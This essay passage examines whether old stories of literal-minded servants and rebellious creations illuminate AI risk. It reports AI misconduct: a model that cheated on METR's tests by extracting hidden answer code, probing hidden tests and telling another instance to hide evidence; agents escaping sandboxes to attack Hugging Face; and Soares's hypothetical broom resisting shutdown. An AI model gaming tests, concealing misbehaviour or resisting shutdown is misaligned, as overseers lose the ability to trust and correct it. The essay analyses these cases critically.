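Soares complained in his talk that journalists illustrate articles about AI risk with pictures of the Terminator. He preferred a still of Mickey Mouse as the apprentice in Disney's *Fantasia*, and he imagined Mickey writing a computer program for the broom. The program gives a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. It predicts what score each available action would lead to, then picks an action with a high expected score. Because the score can only be 1 or 0, the expected score is the same as the probability that the cauldron is full:

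expected score = 1 × P(full) + 0 × P(not full) = P(full)

Filling the cauldron is a less modest goal than it looks. Extra water earns no extra points, but the program is never quite certain that it has succeeded, because the cauldron might have a leak or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. Soares says that a broom with 99.9% confidence and resources to spare will keep looking for ways to raise that figure.

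He gives no further numbers, but they are easy to fill in. Suppose the broom starts with an empty cauldron, and its confidence is 0.99 after one bucket, 0.999 after two and 0.9999 after three. Suppose also that Mickey can subtract 0.002 from the score for each bucket, as a penalty for effort.

| Bucket | Probability that the cauldron is full | Gain from this bucket | Gain after a charge of 0.002 |
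|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.988 |
| Second | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Third | 0.9999 | 0.0009 | −0.0011 |

Without the penalty, the broom never stops, because every extra bucket adds something. With it, the broom fetches the second bucket, which adds 0.009 and incurs a penalty of 0.002, but not the third, which would add only 0.0009.

The score still doesn't include flooding, though Mickey might think that he has solved the problem. The program would calculate the same scores if the workshop were a metre deep in water. The broom stops after two buckets only because there is a penalty for carrying buckets. Suppose it could instead open a sluice gate to the river, with a penalty of 0.0005, and so raise its confidence from 0.999 to 0.9999. It would open the gate, because the gain of 0.0009 is bigger than the penalty.

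Soares writes out some of what Mickey really cares about. A flooded workshop is worth −10, a death is worth −1,000,000, and a funny result is worth +0.2. The penalty for flooding would keep the gate shut in most cases, because opening it has a net gain of only 0.0004, which any flood risk above 1 in 25,000 would outweigh. But Mickey would need a similar penalty for everything else he would hate to see happen, and the broom could still cause any harm he forgot to list.

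Another lesson of the stories is to keep a way to stop the servant. In Soares's version, this is harder than learning a word. If the broom can predict that someone will switch it off before the cauldron is full, it can raise its expected score by preventing that. Soares considers rewarding the broom for being suspended whenever someone has pressed a button. The broom then has a reason to cause or prevent a button press, depending on whether it is easier to be suspended or to fill the cauldron.

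Soares then tries a correction that makes the expected score the same whether the button is on or off. This removes the reason to tamper with the button, but it also makes the program behave as though nobody will ever press it, so the program would approve an update that deleted the button's code. When Soares gave the talk, he and his colleagues hadn't found a scoring rule that met all of their conditions.

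The broom doesn't rebel in this example, and Soares considers the idea of an AI system "breaking free" of its code confused. But his example assumes a program that searches for actions that score highly under a rule a person wrote. Developers train today's language models rather than writing such a rule for each thing the model does. People already disagreed in 1960 about whether the stories still apply to machines that learn.

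### Arthur Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher who had written one of the first programs that learned to play checkers, replied to Wiener in *Science* a few months later. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* has an extract. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that people haven't put in. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules.

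Wiener had begun his article by rejecting almost the same sentence, citing IBM's work on checkers as evidence. He reported that a learning machine could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. So the two men disagreed about what Samuel's own line of research had shown.

Samuel's reply doesn't answer the story of the apprentice, because the broom has no will either. The water rises because the broom does only what the boy's spell tells it to do. Soares accepts Samuel's premise, writing that an AI system's actions "will only ever follow from the execution of the instructions that we initiate", but he still reaches Wiener's conclusion. Samuel's argument is stronger against Wiener's comparison with slaves, which assumes that machines will have purposes of their own.

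Learning makes Samuel's premise harder to apply. As Wiener describes it, a checkers program rates possible moves by adding up weighted factors, such as the number of pieces and their mobility. It then adjusts the weights according to which ones went with winning in earlier games. The programmer supplies the factors and the method of adjustment but not the final weights, and he probably couldn't supply those, because the program plays better with them than he does. Samuel was right if he meant that every weight has a cause somewhere in the program and the games, but wrong if he meant that the programmer intended the weights or could have foreseen what they would do. A person who worries about safety needs the second claim to be true.

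Even very simple systems can surprise their designers in this way. MIRI's transcript recounts an experiment by Bird and Layzell, who used an algorithm that imitates evolution to design an oscillating circuit. The algorithm ignored the capacitor they had provided and used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio, which picked up an oscillating signal from the test equipment and played it back. Nobody had intended this, although nothing in the program was magical or broken.

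In modern neural networks, programmers mostly don't choose the factors either. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and nobody can simply read off what goal, if any, the finished system has. Soares compares this to natural selection, which favoured people only for passing on their genes but produced people who care about love, justice and fun, and who use birth control. An AI system might behave as its developers want during training and then pursue something else in new circumstances. This differs from Midas's fault because even if a developer wrote a perfect wish into the training score, the system might learn a different goal.

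Machine learning has also weakened the warning in "The Monkey's Paw" in one respect. A language model is trained on a great deal of writing about people, so it can infer that someone who asks for £200 doesn't want his son killed. Soares replied to an earlier form of this objection that a system can understand what people mean without changing its goal as a result. That reply is logically correct, but language models usually do interpret requests sensibly, and a crude mistake like the one in the story is no longer the failure that most needs explaining.

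Samuel never changed his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly twenty years later, he drafted comments on an older essay by Wiener for the mathematician P. R. Masani. In them, Samuel (1981) accused the later Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and said Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified.

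Yet Samuel still agreed with Wiener's 1952 remark that the danger of machines lay in "our own stupidities and shortcomings", which is close to the moral of "The Monkey's Paw". He objected to genies but evidently not to every myth, since in one of the drafts he said that Wiener took undue credit for "opening Pandora's box" by comparing brains with computers.

### A model that cheated on its tests

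The best recent comparison with the story comes from an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026), which OpenAI released to selected partners in June 2026. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, tried to estimate the model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time. The model cheated so much that METR couldn't produce a reliable figure.

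METR counts it as cheating when a model does better by exploiting bugs in the test environment, or by using a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. It detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it used intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. In its own documentation for the model, OpenAI also acknowledges instances of cheating, according to Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*.

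| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

Wiener's war game is the story most like this result. Passing the test is meant to show that the model has solved the problem, but the model found ways to pass without solving it, much as Wiener's machine would win on points while losing the country. Anyone who had taken the war game seriously would have had good reason to check how the model got its scores.

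But this is only partly a case of literal obedience. Exploiting a bug that nobody thought to prohibit is like the broom's behaviour, since the apprentice never told it to keep the floor dry. Using a forbidden strategy is disobedience, whereas Midas's golden touch never breaks a rule that he has set. METR also reports that the model concealed misbehaviour, which Goethe's broom never does. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to instruct another instance of the model to hide evidence.

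A defender of the literal reading could say that the relevant wish came earlier, in training. If training rewarded the model for passing tests by whatever means, then cheating fulfills that wish literally, even though it breaks the rules of the later task. This is plausible, but METR doesn't identify the cause of the cheating. It thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

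Because the misbehaviour was fairly open and OpenAI had detected and reported it, METR thought that OpenAI would probably also catch more worrying tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR would be more concerned if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. The sorcerer's apprentice, by contrast, can tell from the depth of the water whether his fix has worked. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

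### What the plot leaves out

The stories usually have one master and one servant. When the sorcerer's apprentice splits the broom, the two halves fetch twice as much water, but they don't divide up the work or pass messages. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents did both when they joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Careful instructions to each agent may not prevent trouble that comes from what the agents do together.

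There is also no competition in the stories. The apprentice wants to avoid carrying water, the couple with the monkey's paw want £200, and none of them is trying to beat a rival. In an interview in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener called the danger of thinking machines "essentially intellectual laziness", which fits the apprentice fairly well. In *God & Golem, Inc.* he even spoke kindly of the apprentice's laziness, and compared him to the boy who was supposed to work a valve on Newcomen's steam engine by hand and rigged the engine to do it for him.

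Wiener was much harder on people he called "gadget worshipers". He thought they liked machines because machines follow orders without objecting and can be blamed for dangerous decisions. He compared using automation for personal profit to simony, the sin of buying and selling church offices, and used the golem story to make the same criticism. In his telling, Rabbi Loew could practise his magic safely because he had won over the Emperor Rudolf, and a modern inventor who proved useful to a computing company could likewise "cast black spells from now till doomsday" at no risk to himself.

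Wiener based this argument on his own observations of business and power, and drew little of it from the tales of literal obedience. The argument also implies a limit to what the tales' advice can achieve. The owner of the bottle factory in Wiener's example would stop the machines if he knew what was happening, but a company afraid of losing to a competitor may know and keep them running.

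## The view that the stories spread unfounded fear

Samuel's complaint that a machine isn't a genie is part of a broader case against creation stories. Its proponents say the stories have taught us to expect mere machines to revolt, so our fear of AI reflects our culture rather than anything about AI. Isaac Asimov made an early version of this argument in his fiction.

### Asimov's safety features

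Asimov defined the Frankenstein complex as "the unreasoning human fear of robots". In a recollection quoted by Roger Clarke, he blamed the influence of *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.* for the stock robot plot of the 1920s, which he began writing against when he was about 20. In a passage that opens Waldrop's *A Question of Responsibility* (1987), he says his robots were "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers". Against his wishes, his publisher took the title *I, Robot* from a 1939 story by Eando Binder that had a Frankenstein complex itself, according to Robohub's *The original "I, Robot" had a Frankenstein complex* (2022).

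From 1942 onwards, Asimov's robots had Three Laws built into their brains:

1. A robot may not injure a person, or let a person come to harm by doing nothing.
2. It must obey people's orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. It must protect itself, unless that conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Asimov thought of the Laws as ordinary safety features. In an essay that Aberystwyth University quotes, he compared them to the hilts on knives and the valves on pressure cookers, and called a robot "simply another artifact", no more sacrilegious than any other. In his view, contrary to the popular Frankenstein myth, making a robot is not blasphemy and the robot's behaviour depends on its design.

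But the Laws also keep part of the myth. Barthelmess and Furbach (2014) point out in *Do we need Asimov's Laws?* that they imply robots are dangerous in general, because otherwise the maker wouldn't need the protection. In most of Asimov's own plots, the Laws cause trouble in unusual circumstances. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), which *Robot Ethics* (2007) summarizes, robots ordered to serve people and guard them from harm end up forbidding them to do almost anything, without any rebellion. Asimov replaced the fear of a monster with the more sensible worry that a product might be faulty.

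### What researchers told McCauley

Lee McCauley, then a robotics researcher at the University of Memphis, learned from Asimov's essays that Asimov fully expected real robots to have the Three Laws. He emailed a handful of researchers to ask whether anyone could build the Laws into robots, and almost all replied. He discussed the question in *AI Armageddon and the Three Laws of Robotics* (2007), and the University of Memphis' *The 3 Laws of Robotics* reproduces five of the replies in full.

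None of the five thought it would be easy to build the Laws into a robot. James Kuffner of Carnegie Mellon asked how he was supposed to encode "come to harm" in a digital computer. His colleague David Bourne said that a robot should look before it moves its arm, but that looking is also an action with possible consequences, so the checking never ends. Maja Matarić of the University of Southern California said that no robotics textbook included the Laws, although the aims behind them were a priority for any robot that works with people. Doug Blank of Bryn Mawr College wrote that most robots couldn't even recognize a person. He added that engineers couldn't wire the rules in, for the same reason that surgeons can't operate on someone's brain to stop him breaking the law.

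Parts of this are out of date, since vision systems now recognise people and language models can discuss at length what counts as harm. Blank also predicted that a robot capable of understanding rules would follow spoken ones about as well as humans do. That prediction has held up better, and it fairly describes the model that METR caught using strategies its tasks had forbidden. Asimov's comparison with knives is weaker than it looked, because everyone knows how to fit a hilt, while the METR case suggests that developers can't yet make a model follow rules reliably.

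The replies are a small and informal sample. McCauley's email also told recipients that the media and Hollywood were fuelling a general fear of robots, and asked about the Laws rather than whether the fear was justified. Only Aaron Sloman of the University of Birmingham addressed the fear itself. He thought that people were more frightening than robots, and that more intelligent machines would be less prone to greed and hatred because they would have "far better goals to pursue". He also expected the threat from robots to stay tiny for the foreseeable future, partly because progress in AI was so hard, but that reassurance no longer holds.

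### The argument in steps

The full case against the stories runs roughly as follows:

1. People feared artificial beings long before anyone could build one.
2. The fear follows a religious pattern, in which God or the gods punish anyone who tries to be like them.
3. The fear credits machines with human drives, such as the wish to dominate.
4. So the fear is no evidence about what machines will do.

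Barthelmess and Furbach defend much of this view. They group the golem with the serpent's promise in Genesis, the Tower of Babel and Greek tales of hubris, and conclude that there is "no real menace by robots". In 2023 Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI, similarly cited Prometheus as a sign of how deeply rooted the fear is in our culture.

Public ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because experts sometimes tell these stories too. Bryson and Kime, in *Just Another Artifact*, describe a 1995 workshop whose participants included Marvin Minsky, Hans Moravec and Sherry Turkle. On the second day, the group began to discuss a future in which machines made all the critical decisions and inevitably decided that humanity wasn't worth supporting. Nobody had designed such machines, so the group had little basis for calling that outcome inevitable.

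The historical claims are weaker than they sound. Barthelmess and Furbach's own survey starts with Homer, who gave Hephaestus golden handmaids with sense, voice and strength, and continues through Pygmalion to the eighteenth century's clockwork figures that wrote and played music. They find no sign that the makers feared their creations. So people imagined artificial beings for many centuries without much dread, and the dread must have come from something other than the idea of such beings.

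One cause they suggest is the Industrial Revolution, when machines came to dominate work and conditions for the working class got much worse. English workers smashed weaving machines, and Parliament made this a capital crime. It would be odd to call a fear that grew out of those years a myth, since it is partly a response to what machines did, or to what their owners did with them.

The other cause is religion. The Prague golem fits this explanation poorly, since the legend doesn't condemn making it. The two authors also contrast the West with Japan, where Shinto has no rule against acting like a god and the robot Astro Boy is a national hero. But they report that the robotics researcher Karl MacDorman found no difference in attitudes in experiments on Japanese and American university staff. They suggest that such educated people may not be typical. That could be right, but the religious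 explanation still lacks the evidence that would best support it.

Even if all the history were correct, the conclusion would be more modest than critics of the stories usually want. The rule for updating a belief on new evidence makes this clear:

odds of danger after = odds of danger before × P(fear | danger) / P(fear | no danger)

Suppose our culture would make people fear AI whether or not it was dangerous, so that both probabilities on the right are 0.9. The fraction is then 1, so the odds don't change. Someone who thought the chance of disaster was 10% before learning about the fear should still think it is 10%. The fear is not evidence of either danger or safety, and a survey that found more of it would make no difference.

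Barthelmess and Furbach still need facts about robots to conclude that there is "no real menace". They offer some reassuring ones, such as cars that detect obstacles and brake. But they also discuss armed drones, which people design to kill, and they want a ban, modelled on the treaty against chemical weapons, on robots that break Asimov's First Law.

An idea can be true even if a novelist had it first. John Brunner wrote about computer worms in a 1975 novel, years before they became a real nuisance. But fiction is not a reliable guide to the future, since other writers of the period expected space pirates.

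### Whether a machine needs drives to be dangerous

The claim about human drives is the best part of the argument because it is about machines, not only the people who fear them. Yann LeCun defended it in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), arguing that AI never had to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that leads to an urge to dominate. At a conference in India in February 2026, covered in ThePrint's *Why 'Godfather of AI' Yann LeCun isn't worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026), he said that people want to dominate because they are social animals who crave prestige, not because they are intelligent. He said machines will want to dominate only "if we hardwire it into them", which "of course" nobody will do. That November, Web3天空之城 reposted an undated talk in *杨立昆：超级AI会夺权统治世界吗？* (2026), with a headline making the similar point that the cleverest people often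 have no wish to rule.

The argument that intelligence and drives are separate is a good reply to both Hollywood and Sloman. If it is correct, a very intelligent machine need not want power or have better goals than ours.

LeCun also thinks today's systems are too weak to take over. In Seoul in October 2026, he called an AI takeover mere science fiction and said current AI isn't clever enough to control humanity, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). But in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says there is "no question" in his mind that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. His long-term reassurance therefore has to rest on the machines' goals and on how carefully people build them.

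The word "hardwire" implies a deliberate choice, but on LeCun's own account, people desire prestige because evolution selected for it, not because anyone put it there on purpose. Soares's point was that training can likewise produce goals nobody intended. Training doesn't reward a model for social rank, so there's no strong reason to expect it to crave prestige. But even if developers keep a promise not to install a drive on purpose, training might still produce drives they didn't intend.

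A machine could also resist control without any such craving. Soares's broom had a reason to stop anyone switching it off. A program that tried to maximize the number of parcels delivered or diseases cured would have the same reason if it planned well enough, and it would also have a use for extra money and computers. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because very different final goals can lead to the same intermediate ones. The argument doesn't depend on the program having an ego, but one can still object that real systems may not pursue a single score so doggedly, or that designers can limit what they do.

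Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta Superintelligence Labs at LeCun's former employer, also leaves motives out of his argument, which is about speed and ability. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* reports his view that it is hard to imagine people controlling AI that improves itself without constraint, or a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than they are. That difficulty doesn't prove much, since things that are hard to imagine do happen.

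The attack on Hugging Face was an early test of these ideas. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that OpenAI's agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the fault lay with "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed environments that were supposed to contain them. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026), by contrast, counts the incident as a case of AI going beyond its task. Neither description requires the agents to have wanted power. If LeCun's is right, agents with no ambitions broke into a company's servers, and it is hard to see why that should leave anyone with "zero concerns". His answer, like Asimov's, is that better design would prevent such failures, but that depends on companies actually building the safeguards.

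The same article cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found early signs of the relevant capabilities but not at levels that could enable a loss of control, and called the risk unusually ambiguous. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, made his best-known remark on the subject, comparing worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He was arguing that the problem was remote, but the comparison is dated now that both OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their models hacked outside organizations during tests.

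### Yudkowsky on fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and is one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, argues against treating fiction as evidence. If alarm about AI came from films, he might be expected to defend them. He calls it a fallacy to generalize from fictional evidence, a phrase that Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, in *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, trace to a talk he gave in 2003. His essay on it followed in October 2007. The main reason, as summarized in MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Logical Fallacy of Generalizing from Fictional Evidence*, is that writers invent and select their material for the sake of a story, so it isn't a representative sample of anything.

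Yudkowsky adds that a storyteller can't say "I don't know". A forecaster can assign probabilities to several outcomes, but a novelist has to decide who opens the airlock and what he is carrying. These details make the story more vivid but less likely to come true. If a scenario has ten independent details and each is 80% likely, the chance that all ten come true is about 11%.

These distortions don't all exaggerate the danger. Yudkowsky quotes Nick Bostrom's observation that nobody makes films in which humanity goes extinct without warning, because a war that heroes can win is more fun to watch. Yudkowsky also complains that people who start from *The Matrix* and *The Terminator* ask who would win the war, and never ask what kinds of mind an engineer might build. This is as much a problem for LeCun as for the people he wants to calm down, since showing that the Terminator is implausible doesn't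 rule out other dangers.

Yudkowsky admits that he isn't immune himself. In a serious discussion of AI, he once replied indignantly that a character in a Vernor Vinge novel had seemed unimpressive only because he had lost most of his hardware, before realising that the character wasn't real. His essay doesn't rule out that science fiction influenced his own fears, but critics still have to answer his arguments, because he has already agreed not to count films as evidence.

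### Falk's stupid machines

Falk (2020), in *Artificial Stupidity*, thinks the fear is misdirected rather than baseless. He accepts that superintelligence may be possible, but complains that "Frankenstein Syndrome", a fearful fascination with superhuman machines, distracts people from stupid machines already in use.

Falk takes his definition of stupidity from Immanuel Kant, who distinguished two kinds. Stupidity of understanding is a lack of the concepts needed to make sense of a situation, and learning can cure it. Stupidity of judgement is the misapplication of concepts a person already has, and learning can make it worse by supplying more concepts to misapply. Falk's example is GoogLeNet, an image-recognition program that won a major competition in 2014. Its top five guesses included the right label for 93.33% of 150,000 new pictures. But it sorted every picture into one of 1,000 categories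 and could not identify a picture that belonged in none of them. Rotating a familiar object can be enough to make such programs give an absurd answer with complete confidence.

Falk wants to replace *Frankenstein* with other stories. In Edmund Spenser's *The Faerie Queene*, the knight Artegall has an iron servant, Talus, who punishes lawbreakers without mercy or fatigue. Artegall pities the criminal Munera but lets Talus chop off her hands and feet anyway. By the end, Artegall sends Talus out alone to punish a whole kingdom. In *Gulliver's Travels*, a professor has forty students crank a machine that shuffles words at random, so that he can write books without thinking. In E. T. A. Hoffmann's "The Sandman", a young man falls in love with a clockwork woman largely because she never interrupts him.

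Talus is no better evidence than Frankenstein's creature by Yudkowsky's standard, and Falk admits that literature can't give engineers concrete advice. Falk's factual case rests mainly on GoogLeNet and similar programs, and it is now dated. Current language models can flag questions outside their knowledge, though not reliably. Falk shows that superintelligence is prominent in bestsellers and Marvel films, but not that people would pay more attention to faulty software without the films.

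Falk's reading of Spenser has lasted better. In it, Artegall gets lazier and more detached the more he relies on Talus, and he stops noticing what is done in his name. A knight who had stopped checking would be just as exposed to a clever servant with plans of its own, so the reading doesn't depend on Talus being stupid. Falk also suspects that the fear of clever machines persists because certain companies and intellectuals have an interest in stoking it by overstating how intelligent their machines are.

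## The view that the stories promote their tellers

Falk's suspicion that certain companies and intellectuals have an interest in stoking fear is now a common complaint about AI developers. Critics say that talk of godlike or deadly AI raises the standing of the people who build it, because only very powerful people could make something so dangerous. This charge is about what the tellers gain from the stories, so it could be right even if AI is dangerous.

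### Who makes the charge

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who used to work on Google's Ethical AI team, begin their 2025 book *The AI Con* with a meeting in Washington, D.C., in late 2023. There, Senator Chuck Schumer asked a group of AI researchers, investors and campaigners for their p(doom), the probability that AI will kill us all. Their answers ranged from 0 to 90%.

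Bender and Hanna think such numbers come from fantasy and give the people in the room an inflated sense of their importance. They accuse "con men" of bringing science-fiction Terminators and paper-clip machines into discussions with governments, which makes the technology's creators look "powerful—if not godlike". Meanwhile, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched his driver's licence to footage of a theft.

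The meeting doesn't fit this view well, though. Anthropic and OpenAI both had people there, but so did universities, and a senator asked for the numbers. Many people who tell frightening stories about AI also don't sell it.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry has set the terms of debate by drawing on old stories about intelligent machines and by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. On this view, calling AI dangerous flatters its makers, because only geniuses could build something so dangerous. Ball adds that they now seem to believe the myth themselves, in which case they aren't lying when they repeat it.

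### Insincerity, benefit and concealment

Critics often run three different claims together, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What it alleges | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Insincerity | The speakers don't believe their own warnings | Private messages or conduct that contradict their public statements |
| Benefit | The warnings bring the speakers money, status or influence, whether or not they believe them | Investors, customers or lawmakers treating a company better because of its warnings |
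| Concealment | Talk of a creature with its own will hides decisions that people made | An event that people's choices caused, and an audience that blames the machine after hearing it described as a creature |

Few of the critics argue that the people telling these stories are insincere. Bender and Hanna say that sellers of AI sometimes seem to believe their own marketing, and that what matters is that the marketing works. Ball, in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), thinks that the Anthropic employees who raised the alarm in September 2026 acted in good faith. The technology critic Paris Marx comes closer to alleging bad faith in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026), whose full headline adds "So It Can Fill Its Pockets". But a company can sincerely hold a belief that it profits from and wants other people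 to share.

Alberto Garzón, a Spanish politician, makes the argument about benefit most directly in *Have we lost control over AI?* (2026). He believes that the engineers mean what they say, but that when they warn that AI could kill us, they also tell investors how much more it can do than before, and investors hear a promise of profit. He points out that AI companies' share prices have risen sharply through years of such warnings. That is weak evidence, because the products also improved a great deal in those years, and investors would have noticed that without the warnings. A better test would compare similar companies whose leaders do and don't warn of disaster. Garzón doesn't make that comparison, and neither do Ball or Bender and Hanna.

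The claim of concealment has the best evidence, most of it from the attack on Hugging Face. Ball complains that the press widely described OpenAI's model as having "gone rogue", like a serial killer. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who says OpenAI had turned off safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. She adds that they could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention. Her account is much stronger as a statement about who was responsible than as reassurance about the machine, since Wiener's bottle-factory owner could also have stopped his machines if he had known that he should.

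Ball also objects to an outside report on the attack, which described agents as "coordinators" and "recruiters" working on "R&D projects". The linguist Brigitte Nerlich told him that nobody had described the companies in the same way, as principal investigators with norms and ethics to follow. Mitchell was able to list OpenAI's mistakes, so they were still public knowledge. The complaint is that the wording drew attention away from them. Testing whether it also changed whom readers blamed would require giving two groups the same facts in different words.

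Garzón calls Frankenstein's monster a convenient story that distracts us from the doctor. This is true of the popular myth, but hardly of Shelley's novel, whose readers have argued about the doctor's guilt for two centuries. Garzón also goes too far when he says that people program all of an AI system's objectives in advance, because training can produce goals that nobody chose. But this mistake doesn't undermine his conclusion that whoever deploys a system without controls is responsible even when it does something unforeseen.

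### Researchers who helped build the myth

If the industry profits from old stories, it matters who spread them. C. Dianne Martin argued in 1993 that journalists had created the popular image of the computer as an awesome thinking machine, while computer scientists tried to correct it. Natale and Ballatore (2020) dispute this in *Imagining the thinking machine*. They searched *Scientific American* and *New Scientist* from the 1950s to the early 1970s, found about 1,800 articles on computing and related subjects, and closely read about 100 from each magazine. Researchers often wrote for these magazines, so their articles show what they told people outside their field.

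Natale and Ballatore found a habit of describing machines in words used for living things. In 1955 the mathematician John Kemeny wrote that there was no conclusive evidence of an essential gap between man and machine. In 1971 *New Scientist* ran the headline "Japanese Robot Has Real Feeling" above a report about a robot with a sense of touch. They also found a habit of promising that future successes would make up for present failures. A 1960 article suggested that AI might help to cure cancer, on the grounds that cancer could be defined as an error in a control system. In 1964 a contributor was confident that within twenty years a single computer would control the traffic in the busier parts of cities.

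*Imagining the thinking machine* also found constant argument, even in the optimistic years. In 1951 the physicist Louis Ridenour calculated that a brain made of vacuum tubes would need a skyscraper to house it, the power of Niagara Falls to run it and all the water in the falls to cool it. The paper argues that such criticism helped to keep the myth alive by drawing attention to it, much as sceptics and believers together sustain interest in the paranormal. Histories of AI usually treat criticism as the disillusionment that follows a period of hype. If the paper is right, Ball's article also helps to publicize the story he wants to challenge.

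The study is good evidence that researchers took part in making the myth. It can't show how common this was, because the two scholars chose articles for their relevance. It also doesn't show that researchers gained anything from frightening people, since most of these examples are hopeful. Natale and Ballatore, like Falk, don't use "myth" to mean a falsehood, so the study isn't an argument that thinking machines are impossible. In 1973 *New Scientist* reported that a computer able to beat an international chess master was still a long way off, and in 1996 IBM's Deep Blue won a game against Garry Kasparov.

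### Origin stories as charters

An idea from anthropology suggests how a story might bring its tellers influence as well as attention. Bronisław Malinowski, who lived among the Trobriand Islanders of Papua New Guinea from 1915 to 1918, noticed that their origin stories justified land claims by describing where ancestors had come out of the ground. He called such a story a charter because it shows who is entitled to what.

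In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) applies this to Silicon Valley. She writes that founders who cast themselves as visionary disruptors are "chartering authority" as well as promoting a brand. She counts the story that AI will either save us or kill us all as one of these charters. In her view, people who fear extinction and people who want to speed AI up both assume that human-level general AI is inevitable, and disagree only about how it will turn out.

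Programmable Mutter's *Machine god metaphors eat your brain* gives an example that supports Schmer-Galunder. Two scenarios by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, predict almost the same superhuman AI. In one, humanity probably ends up extinct or kept as pets, and in the other, people have gods as servants. According to the newsletter, arguing over whether machine gods are good or evil discards information that people need. But Schmer-Galunder's claim about inevitability is too broad. Soares and Yudkowsky called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the "if" allows that nobody might build it.

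Schmer-Galunder doesn't show anyone gaining authority from a story the way a Trobriand family gained land. The most likely place to find an example is in how AI companies describe their own beginnings. Mallaby, who has written a book about DeepMind, tells Mounk in the interview *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence* that two of DeepMind's founders met at a lecture on safety. Elon Musk and Sam Altman then planned OpenAI as a more responsible rival to DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't safe enough.

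A founder can use this history to justify building AI, by arguing that if dangerous AI is coming anyway, the people who saw the danger first should be the ones to build it. The argument assumes that somebody else would otherwise build it and that the founder would do so more safely. The history supports neither assumption. If anything, it gives reason to doubt the second, because three companies in turn set out to be the safe one.

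### Jack Clark's creature

A speech by Jack Clark at a conference in Berkeley shows how hard it is to separate the three claims. Clark is a former technology journalist who co-founded Anthropic and heads its policy work. In the speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) recalls seeing frightening shapes in his dark bedroom as a child. When he turned on the light, they were a pile of clothes or a lampshade. With AI, he says, we turn on the light and find "true creatures". He calls AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and adds that, as in the best fairy tales, we made the creature ourselves.

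Clark says he is afraid partly because developers grow these systems more than they design them, and so don't fully understand the result. He also points to tests of Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's latest model at the time, which found more signs that it could tell what situation it was in. His other reason is that AI systems were starting to write parts of the code used to build their successors. He says that none of this depends on whether the systems are conscious. He asks the public to force companies like his to publish data on jobs, on users' mental health and on AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

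Clark published the speech in his newsletter on 13 October 2025. The next day David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", replied on X. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and blamed it for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting startups. Regulatory capture means a company gets the rules written in its own favour, for example by backing requirements that smaller rivals can't afford to meet. Frustration with Anthropic had already been building for months by then, according to *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025).

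Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The following week, Anthropic promised useful products and honesty about both risks and benefits in a statement that Market Briefs quotes. These replies dealt with Anthropic's politics and intentions, but not with whether talking about creatures helps the company regardless of its intentions.

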